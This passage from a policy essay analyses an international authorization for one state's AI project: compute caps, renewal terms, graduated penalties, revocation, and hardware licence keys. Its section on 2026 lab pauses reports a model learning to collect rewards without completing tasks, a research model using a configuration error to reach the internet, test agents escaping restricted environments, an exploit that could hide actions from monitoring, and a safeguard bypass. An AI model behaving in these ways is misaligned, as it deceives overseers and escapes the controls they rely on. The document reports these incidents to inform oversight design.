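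Someone who wants the cap to stay could sabotage the condition that there be no AI-related incidents by staging one. Finke thinks a more serious flaw is that a quiet period under restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without them. The paper cites a database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the condition might fail without any sabotage. The high mark for verifiability looks generous to me, because the parties could easily agree that an incident had happened but dispute who caused it.

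If State B could refuse to renew State A's authorization because of an accident, B would again have a reason to arrange one in the final year. An incident should therefore count against A only after the panel has traced it to A's own system and ruled out outside interference.

### Five years, perhaps two more

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the signatories would set up an organization to propose conditions for lifting the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the signatories could not agree on the proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

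Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, not the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its members first promised to study the problem, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke changes the order because AI develops much faster than ozone loss. The limits would apply from the first day, and only the terms for lifting them would come later.

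The weak point is that the cap would apparently end if the states agreed on nothing, since extending it also needs their agreement. A government that opposed the cap could therefore end it by rejecting every proposal for five years. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity looks too unlikely. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the halt lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so deadlock helps whoever wants to keep it.

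A signatory could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke gets this figure from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a datacenter for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the cap roughly matches what one American datacenter contributes to a leading training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale datacenter takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier facility to be completed took about four. A signatory that gives notice when construction begins is therefore free of the cap by the time the fastest builder could finish.

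That leaves no margin for noticing the construction late. If the signatory's spies took two months to find the site, the signatory would still be under the cap for two months after the outsider's datacenter opened, though the outsider would also need time to train a model. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

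For State A's authorization, the method for setting the notice period is more useful than the number. The scenario concerns a signatory that wants to escape a cap, whereas B would have to give A enough notice to make its project safe before B resumed its threats. The notice period should therefore depend on how long A needs to stop training, secure the weights and let inspectors confirm both. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside state could develop frontier AI, because states have used withdrawal clauses controversially in the past.

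### Five years at the pace of AI

Five years is an ordinary term for a treaty, but AI may change a great deal in that time. If the time horizon of the best models, as METR measures it, doubles every four months, it will double 15 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 33,000. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the parties signed, the best models five years later could do 33,000-hour tasks, which would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. Finke's two extra years would bring the total to 21 doublings, a factor of about two million.

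These figures are not a forecast. The trend could slow, and a compute cap might itself slow A's project. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow by a factor of only about 380 in five years, and the one-hour model's successor could do a little over two months of work. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the time horizon. But even at the slower rate, B would still be bound in the fifth year by a promise it made about a very different model.

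Shorter terms help keep the promise in line with current circumstances, but each renewal is another chance for the bargain to fail. The table assumes that every renewal has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to A's conduct.

| Length of term | Growth in one term, doubling every 4 months | Growth in one term, doubling every 7 months | Renewals needed to reach five years | Chance that all succeed |
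|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 9 | 39% |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 4 | 66% |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 2 | 81% |
| 5 years | 33,000 times | 380 times | 0 | 100% |

The last column probably makes long terms look better than they are. Governments may find it easier to renew for six months than for five years, because they commit to less. B might not wait for the end of a five-year term if A's model frightened it in the third year. It could look for a pretext to complain, or secretly sabotage the project. A may therefore benefit more from a shorter permission that B still finds tolerable than from a longer one that B regrets.

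Short terms also make it harder for A to plan, which the table leaves out. A would be foolish to spend a year building a datacenter under a permission that lasts six months. Once A has built the datacenter, B can demand something new at every renewal, and A has more to lose each time by refusing. The American demands over New START show how far such demands can stray from the original subject. Each end date would also tempt A to finish training before its protection ran out, and cutting safety testing is an obvious way to save time. The parties could reduce this temptation by deciding on renewal several months before the term ends, and by protecting the site for a while after it ends as long as training has stopped.

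It may be better to renew the restrictions often and the permission rarely. A's protection could last for five years while the parties reset the cap on its training compute every year. If they failed to agree on a new cap, the old one would fall automatically, roughly as fast as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. A's project would then make little progress until they agreed. B might be content with that and refuse to negotiate, so the arrangement would still favour B. But a failed negotiation would slow A's project without exposing its datacenter to attack.

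## Graduated conditions and partial penalties

Lowering the compute cap can also serve as a penalty. If inspectors caught State A in a small breach, States B and C could lower the cap for a few months and leave the rest of the bargain unchanged. Without an option like this, small breaches may go unpunished, because revoking the authorization hurts the states that enforce it as well as the project.

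### What a penalty costs the enforcers

Suppose A runs slightly over its compute cap. The breach benefits the project by 5 and harms B and C by 5, in whatever units they use to compare gains and losses. Revocation would harm B and C by 30, because their inspectors would have to leave and they would again be unable to monitor the project. Since revocation would harm them more than the breach does, B and C tolerate the breach. A can work this out too, so the threat does not deter it, however much revocation would hurt A.

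Revocation would not recover what B and C have already lost to breaches, so they would gain from revoking only if they expected more than six further breaches. This is true even after seven breaches, when they have lost 35, which is more than the loss from revocation.

Now suppose B and C can also impose a penalty that reduces the project's payoff by 8 and their own by 2. Losing 2 to prevent the next harm of 5 is worthwhile for them, so A should believe the threat, and the penalty would turn A's gain of 5 from cheating into a loss of 3. If inspectors catch only 81% of breaches, as in the earlier example with two independent alarms, the expected penalty is about 6.5, which still exceeds A's gain. If they catch fewer than 62.5%, A profits from cheating and the penalty has to be larger.

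Revocation is still a believable response to a grave breach. If a hidden datacenter would harm B and C by 100, and revocation would prevent most of that harm, they would accept the loss of 30 from revoking.

### Iran's breaches from 2019 to 2025

Iran broke the nuclear deal in steps, and the later ones were the more serious.

| Date | Iran's conduct | European response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the limit on its uranium stockpile and the 3.67% cap on enrichment, reaching about 4.5% | Warnings |
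| January 2020 | Announces that it will no longer observe the deal's limits on enrichment | Start of the dispute procedure |
| January 2021 | Begins enriching to 20% | Statements of concern |
| April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60% | Talks on restoring the deal |
| October 2023 | Continues enriching to 60% | Refusal to lift sanctions that were due to end |
| August 2025 | Has accumulated over 400 kg enriched to 60% | Snapback |

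Davenport told Just Security that by 2025 these breaches had brought Iran technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons. No step before that year was enough to make the Europeans restore UN sanctions. Enriching uranium to 4.5% does not make a bomb, and snapback would have ended a deal that still gave inspectors access to Iran's nuclear sites.

The dispute procedure should have given the Europeans a smaller penalty than snapback. When they started it on 14 January 2020, they said they wanted to preserve the deal, but the procedure offered them only more meetings, the right to stop performing their own commitments, and eventually snapback. Stopping their own commitments would not have hurt Iran much, because American sanctions had already removed most of what Europe could take away. Affaki notes that SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, had disconnected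 Iranian banks in November 2018. INSTEX, the company European governments set up to help trade with Iran, had seen virtually no use. Davenport likewise expected the return of UN sanctions in 2025 to have little economic impact.

A small penalty works only if the project still has something to lose. B and C could therefore provide the benefits they promised A in stages, for instance by issuing a new license for A's chip imports every three months, so that they always have something to withhold without ending the authorization.

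The European decision in October 2023 to keep some sanctions in place was the closest thing to a medium-sized penalty. It came more than four years after the first breach, and it gave Russia grounds to accuse the Europeans of default, which a partial penalty clearly permitted by the text would not have done.

The calculation only partly explains why the Europeans waited so long. From 2021 they also hoped to bring the United States back into the deal, which would have been a reason to wait even if snapback had had few drawbacks. The calculation better explains their choice in 2025, because the threat of snapback was about to expire and, with inspections already halted, they had less to lose by ending the deal.

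### Ostrom's small fines

The best-known evidence for graduated penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farming and herding communities that had managed a shared resource for generations, such as Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. One feature the long-lasting institutions had in common was a *graduated response*, in which penalties rise with the gravity or repetition of a breach. The penalty for a first offence was often small, sometimes much less than the offender could gain by breaking the rule, but a persistent offender could eventually lose access to the resource.

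Ostrom argues that most users will keep the rules if they believe that most others do too. A small fine shows the offender that the guards are alert and reassures everyone else. A heavy fine on a farmer who took extra water in a desperate season may only cause resentment.

Part of this also applies to rival states. If B imposed a small penalty, A would see that the inspectors are competent, and C would see that B takes the rules seriously but isn't looking for an excuse to wreck the project. An honest mistake at a datacenter is also like the farmer's bad season, because a harsh response would teach A to hide the next mistake.

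But Ostrom's villagers mostly wanted each other's farms to survive, because they shared the upkeep of the canals. B may be glad to see A's project fail, so A will suspect the motive behind even a small fine. The villagers also had many chances to correct a neighbour, and one stolen turn of water did little permanent damage, whereas a single training run might do far more. Ostrom's cases were also institutions that lasted, so it is hard to tell whether small fines kept them stable or whether they could be lenient because they were already stable. Her finding is good support for small penalties at the low end of a graduated scale, but it gives B little reason to be patient about a hidden datacenter.

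### A ladder for State A

The ladder below relies on the fact-finding panel proposed earlier for snapback complaints. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Entry condition | Decision-maker | Time limit | Stepping back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A discrepancy in A's records or an unexplained alarm | Chief inspector, B or C | 5 days | Inspectors can confirm A's answer |
| Added inspection | A late or inadequate explanation | Chief inspector | 30 days, renewable once | Inspectors resolve the discrepancy |
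| Lower compute cap | A confirmed overrun, or a second late report within a year | Panel, using a formula in the text | 90 days | 90 days of accurate records |
| Suspension of one activity | A breach or danger limited to one site, model or type of work | Chief inspector at once; panel confirms within 15 days | 30 days, renewable by the panel | A repairs the fault and inspectors test the repair |
| Full suspension | Refused entry, evidence of a hidden site, or loss of control of a model | Chief inspector, or B or C after giving the panel evidence | 15 days, or 60 if the panel confirms the facts | A admits inspectors and removes the danger |
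| Revocation | A confirmed grave breach, or failure to meet the conditions of a full suspension | B or C complains; panel confirms the facts; permission ends unless the parties vote to keep it | Permanent, after a notice period | A needs a new authorization |

B's pledge not to attack stays in force at every step before revocation takes effect. Otherwise A would have little reason to stop its machines and admit more inspectors.

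The seriousness of the breach should determine where on the ladder the response begins. If B had to use every step in order, the time limits before revocation would add up to 215 days, even without renewals. In that time, the hidden cluster from the earlier examples could do about 92 times the banned amount of computation. Evidence of a hidden site therefore leads directly to full suspension.

The penalty for exceeding the compute cap can use the same ratio as the opening example, where the penalty was 1.6 times the gain. Suppose the cap limits A's total training compute in each quarter. If A went 100 units over, its allowance for the next quarter would fall by 160. With a fixed formula, the parties don't have to negotiate the size of the penalty, and the penalty does little harm to B and C. But computing power may be worth more to A now than in three months, especially if A is trying to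 finish before a rival, and the parties would then need a larger multiple.

Time limits also protect A from penalties that continue only because no one has ended them. If the panel fails to rule within 15 days, the suspension should end, unless A caused the delay by refusing the panel access. Once A has met the conditions for easing a penalty, the chief inspector should certify this within a few days. B's consent should not be required, because B could withhold it and make a 30-day suspension permanent.

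### Whether the ladder invites small breaches

People can come to treat a modest penalty as the price of breaking a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten daycare centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, and did not fall again after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started treating late collection as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

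A could reason in the same way. Suppose inspectors catch half of its small breaches, and A loses 8 each time it is caught. It then loses an average of 4 per breach, so a breach that gains it 5 leaves it 1 ahead on average. Given twenty such opportunities, A would take them all, for an average net gain of 20, while B and C would lose 100.

Penalties that rise with repetition remove most of this profit. If the penalty doubles to 16 once inspectors have caught A, the expected penalty for another breach is 8, and A should stop. By then it would have committed two breaches on average, harming B and C by 10 instead of 100. The doubling can't go far, however, if the enforcers' own costs rise in proportion. The second penalty would cost them 4, which is still less than the harm they are trying to prevent, but a third would cost them 8, and the original credibility problem would return. Enforcers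 therefore have to rely mostly on penalties that cost them little, and they should eventually treat a long record of small breaches as a grave breach.

A should have to undo a breach as well as accept the penalty for it. Parents had nothing more to do after paying the fine, but A would still have to disconnect the forbidden network link. A breach should come off A's record after perhaps two years without another, because some recorded breaches will have been false alarms.

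A determined cheater might still accept a few penalties to test what inspectors can see. Graduated penalties can't prevent that, but a clause that offers only revocation is worse, because the cheater could run the same tests without any penalty.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies imposed several of these steps on themselves in 2026. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), which concerns a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of these measures involve reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

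| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Repair and re-certification of flawed environments |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
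| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New automated monitoring, or manual review |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Escape tests by AI agents, and repairs |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety |

These cases show that a developer can stop part of its work and restart it in stages. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one and let each resume when it met the new standard, giving priority to safety research. A developer that objected that its project could only run in full or not at all would not be credible.

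OpenAI also applies a reversed default to its own staff. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Inspectors at A's site could use the same rule for short stoppages, although OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

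Another partial penalty could be to undo the excess training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to collect rewards without completing its tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. If A trained for three days above its cap, inspectors could require it to discard those three days and resume from a copy saved before them. This would cancel the gain almost exactly, provided A had not kept a copy of the later version.

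The companies' conditions for resuming were less reliable. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped again, more broadly. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then used AI agents to test its defences, and they escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found and resumed on 1 October.

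In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In every row of the table, the developer that had the problem also decided when it was over, whereas rival governments would want their own inspectors to decide.

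None of this shows whether partial penalties deter a developer, because the companies paused voluntarily and could choose for how long.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government imposed an 18-day suspension on Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

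The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The weaker models Anthropic tested, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but it had reason to complain about the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

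Access was restored in a more orderly way than it was withdrawn. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order was written as a partial restriction but became a total one because nobody had built a way to apply it selectively. The same could happen to A if its inspectors suspended one type of training in a datacenter that could not separate that type from the rest. Before the authorization takes effect, A should have to show that it can stop each listed activity separately.

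The government also had no agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. With such a scale, the government might have given Anthropic a deadline to fix a minor bypass and reserved suspension for a severe one.

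### Europe's power over market access

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already sets out graduated enforcement measures for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has had the power to use them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, it may open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

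The binding offer is worth copying. When inspectors find a fault, A could propose its own repair, and the panel could make that repair a condition of the authorization, so that failing to carry it out would be a breach. This would often be quicker than having B and C design the remedy.

The Commission's strongest measures restrict access to the European market, and they would not stop a training run in another country. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would have little effect on a government project that sold nothing in Europe. Graduated penalties work best on companies that need European customers. Europe lacked similar leverage over Iran because their trade had largely disappeared before Europe wanted to use it.

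### How competition wears down a pledge

Anthropic's policy on pausing was once closer to a single large penalty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

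The reasoning resembles that of B and C when they tolerate a small breach. Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing fully, and its pause would have prevented little harm if the others had carried on. The company dropped the pledge and then made several smaller pauses within the same year. That fits the argument for partial penalties, although the summer's incidents had also made carrying on as before less attractive.

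Competition can also weaken the smaller steps. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it for research on improving later models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the period is 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

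A company can change conditions it sets for itself. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. State A could not change the conditions of an authorization by itself, because B and C would have to agree. But if its rivals were catching up during a suspension, A would feel the same competitive pressure as a company, and might restart early or hide some of its work. B and C could reduce that pressure by promising to keep their own training runs below the ordinary limit while A's machines were idle, and by letting A's inspectors check.

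## What revocation brings back

If State A fails to meet the conditions of a full suspension and the parties revoke its authorization, State B's promise to leave the project alone also ends. The return of the old threats could then mean any of four things, which differ in who brings them about and whether they are lawful.

| Consequence | What brings it about | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed sanctions | B and C restore their own trade restrictions, or a snapback restores UN sanctions | Usually |
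| Renewed threat of sabotage | B's pledge ends | No more than it was before the pledge |
| Legal permission to use force | A Security Council decision, or an armed attack by A | Revocation does not supply it |
| Technical shutdown | Somebody cuts the power or withholds a licence that the chips need | Yes, if A agreed to it in advance |

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense if an armed attack occurs. B's pledge was in addition to this ban, so revocation removes only the pledge. If bombing A's datacenter would have been unlawful before the parties signed, it is still unlawful after they revoke.

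B's threat of an air strike has the same problem. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. An authorization that "suspends" the threat might be read as a sign that A once accepted it as legitimate, so A would be wise to insist on a sentence denying this.

The law is less clear on cyber sabotage, because lawyers disagree about whether an operation that only spoils a training run counts as force. The law on *countermeasures*, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, lets a state respond to another's breach with acts that would otherwise be unlawful. These acts must be proportionate, aim to bring the offender back into compliance, and involve no force. If the authorization were legally binding and A had hidden a datacenter, B might be able to justify a limited cyber operation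 as a countermeasure. B could not use this justification if the parties revoked the authorization because A's model proved unexpectedly dangerous, since A would not have breached any obligation.

### The revival argument over Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the strongest precedent for the opposite view, that permission to use force can return after a breach. In November 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized the use of "all necessary means" by states helping Kuwait. Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, including the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. In November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply.

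The United States and the United Kingdom sought a further resolution in early 2003, failed to get it, and invaded Iraq without it. Both argued that the 1990 authorization had revived. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, made the best-known version of this argument in a short answer to Parliament on 17 March.

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| In 1990 the Council authorized force to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area | The purpose was to free Kuwait, which the coalition had done by 1991 |
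| The ceasefire suspended that authority without ending it | The Council declared a formal ceasefire and kept any further steps for itself |
| A material breach of the ceasefire terms revives the authority | The Council set the terms, so only the Council could decide to resume the war |
| In 2002 the Council found a material breach and offered a final opportunity | A finding of breach does not itself authorize force |
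| Iraq failed to take the opportunity | Resolution 1441 sent any such failure back to the Council "for assessment" |
| The Council had to discuss the failure but did not have to make a further decision | Several members voted for the resolution on the understanding that force would not be automatic |

Earlier practice gives the argument some support. When American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq again in December 1998 after it had obstructed inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite this second bombing as a precedent for the use of force in their own draft. But Russia and China condemned the bombing, so it is poor evidence that the Council's members agreed on the rule.

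The weakest point is who decides that a breach has revived the authority, and even the two invading governments disagreed. Goldsmith's confidential advice of 7 March 2003 gave the British view that the Council had to determine the breach. The Americans thought any member state could judge it as a matter of fact, and Goldsmith knew of no other state that agreed with them. He thought there was a "reasonable case" for acting without another resolution, but that a court might well reject it and that a new resolution would be safest. His public answer ten days later left out these doubts.

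Britain's official Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that the way the government had decided it had a legal basis for war was "far from satisfactory". Goldsmith had asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's office did so the next day, but the Inquiry could not establish what grounds he had relied on. In practice, the British finding that Iraq had missed its last chance was therefore one head of government's opinion. The Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, which it thought only a proper court could do. A Dutch official inquiry, the Davids Committee, had gone further in 2010 and concluded that Resolution 1441 could not reasonably be read as letting individual states use force.

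State B could not use the revival argument even if it were sound. The Council authorized force against Iraq in 1990, but it has never authorized force against an AI project, so revoking A's authorization would not revive any authority to use force. B would first need the Council to authorize force, and A or one of its allies might have a veto. The drafters should still state that the end of the authorization does not permit force. The 1991 ceasefire resolution did not make clear whether the 1990 authorization had ended, and governments were still arguing about it twelve years later.

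### Article XII and the sabotage threat

Article XII of the MIRI draft is meant to supply the permission that revocation alone does not. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. MIRI's summary describes them as narrow, targeted operations for cases where other methods are ineffective. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

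Scher and colleagues also put limits on the attacker. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the operation once the danger has gone, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. In return, the other parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action.

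The sabotage threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has none of these rules, and a rival's alarm is enough to trigger it. They want rivals to publicize the escalation ladder and their readiness to climb it, but they also value cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion. An attacker that hides its part in an operation can't publish the conditions for ending it, so A would not know what to change to make the attacks stop. Covert sabotage does have the advantage that A can ignore it without losing face, whereas a public statement might push A to respond.

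Article XII rests on the right of self-defence, which the draft extends to pre-emptive action. That extension is doubtful under current law. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence against a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A training run is also harder to describe as an imminent attack than a missile on a launch pad. Scher and colleagues would answer that by the time a superintelligence attacks anyone, it is too late to defend against it. If governments came to believe that, the law might well change.

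Consent is a better basis for the article among the states that sign it, although lawyers dispute how far a state can agree in advance to the use of force on its own territory. The article also covers states that never joined, and consent cannot justify strikes on them.

It also leaves the Iraq problem mostly unsolved, because each party judges the evidence for itself and acts before any review. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could then block a finding against its own attack. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines for settling disputes will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

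A state that leaves the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time, and remain subject to Article XII afterwards, so leaving does not restore its earlier position. A similar duty would make revocation far more serious for A than losing B's pledge alone, and A would probably demand much stronger protection against a wrongful complaint before accepting that duty.

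### Threats that have gone unused for years

If the parties revoke in the fourth year, whether A fears B's threats will depend on what happened to each of them during the suspension.

A chip embargo is the easiest threat to carry out, but it works slowly. If A had imported 50,000 chips a year for three years, it would still own 150,000 when the embargo returned. A would have trouble expanding or replacing old machines, but it could keep training. B's chip makers would also have come to depend on A's orders and might lobby against the embargo.

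B's ability to sabotage A's computers fades faster, because A updates its software and repairs flaws, and any insiders B has recruited may change jobs. B could maintain its access only by continuing to break into A's network while its pledge was in force. If A found the intruders, it could not easily tell whether they were there to spy or to cause damage, because the same access often allows both. The pledge should therefore specify whether it forbids only interference or also the preparations for it. Even under a strict pledge, B would know a good deal about the site from its inspectors.

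Missiles remain usable, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic ones. But A might use the authorization to build datacenters underground. By their estimate, an underground site might take three to five years to build if an ordinary one takes a year. A five-year authorization would cover that whole period and protect the site from sabotage. The parties should agree that A may not bury or fortify its datacenters, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for rivals in general.

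A might still doubt that B would carry out its threat. B's leaders would have to risk a war over a project they had tolerated for years, and A could point out that most of its work had been lawful. The threat is more believable if A has hidden a datacenter than if the two sides dispute a test result. A technical shutdown, unlike the other threats, does not depend on B's resolve.

### Jointly held keys

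Finke describes a proposal in which the states in an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke considers this the more favourable case for an agreement.

The key would be cryptographic and would sign short-lived licences for AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny circuits across each chip, each controlling some essential function. A licence adds to the chip's usage allowance, which computation uses up. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working properly until a new licence arrives. The chip therefore needs no "off" signal, which might never reach it in an unknown, shielded building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate tamper-proof processor that could enforce a wider set of rules. Anyone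 from the chip's owner to a group of states could control those rules.

Such a licence is a reversed default built into hardware, because the work stops unless someone agrees to continue it. It could also stop a hidden datacenter without B having to find it, as long as the chips there contained the mechanism. How soon the work stops depends on the length of the licence. With a seven-day licence, the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples could still perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after the last renewal, three times the level that the MIRI draft bans. With a one-day licence, it could perform less than half the banned level. Since Petrie's allowance counts operations, the parties could also limit computation directly.

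Short licences make accidents more likely. Petrie warns that a severed connection would keep new licences from arriving, and that destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. He suggests keeping backup keys in several places, issuing licences that last for days, and delivering licences by satellite or by hand in an emergency. In his design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip is switched on, so A would need new licences after a power cut.

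The number of key holders who must sign matters at least as much. Suppose A needs a new licence every day for five years, and B and C each fail to sign on 0.1% of days because of independent technical faults. If A needs both signatures, it should expect between three and four stoppages. If either signature is enough, the chance of any stoppage is about 0.2%.

A stoppage could also be deliberate. B might withhold its key to win a trade dispute, without using force or even filing a complaint. Governments already worry about this kind of dependence on friendly countries. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. If A also held a key to B's datacenters, B would have more reason not to withhold its own, but one dispute might then shut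 down both countries' projects.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses requiring approval from all or most of a defined group of governments, which could reduce any one party's control. But if every government must approve continued operation, each can stop it alone. A better arrangement for A would give one key each to B, C and the fact-finding panel, and require any two signatures to keep the chips running. B could not stop the project alone, but it could if the panel confirmed its complaint and also withheld its signature. This closely matches the rule recommended earlier for snapback and has the same weakness if the panel is not independent.

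Both sides also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a bloc that designed the licence mechanism for another bloc's chips could build in flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This protects against a hidden flaw but adds another way for an accidental fault to stop the work.

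None of this would be ready for an authorization signed soon. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer still to displace older chips. For now, the practical method is to disconnect the datacenter from its main and backup power supplies. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could verify this from the datacenter's power use. Cutting the power would also shut down any unrelated computing in the building, so A should house its AI chips separately. Unlike withholding a licence, this method works only if A lets someone disconnect the power.

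Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which the United States and China install switches that let either permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. A temporary lock seems preferable because the parties can correct a mistake by issuing a new licence. A permanent shutdown would leave A with useless hardware even if the panel later cleared it.

### What A keeps

Locking A's chips, or taking them back under a right of return, stops further work but leaves A with any copies of the model it has already trained.

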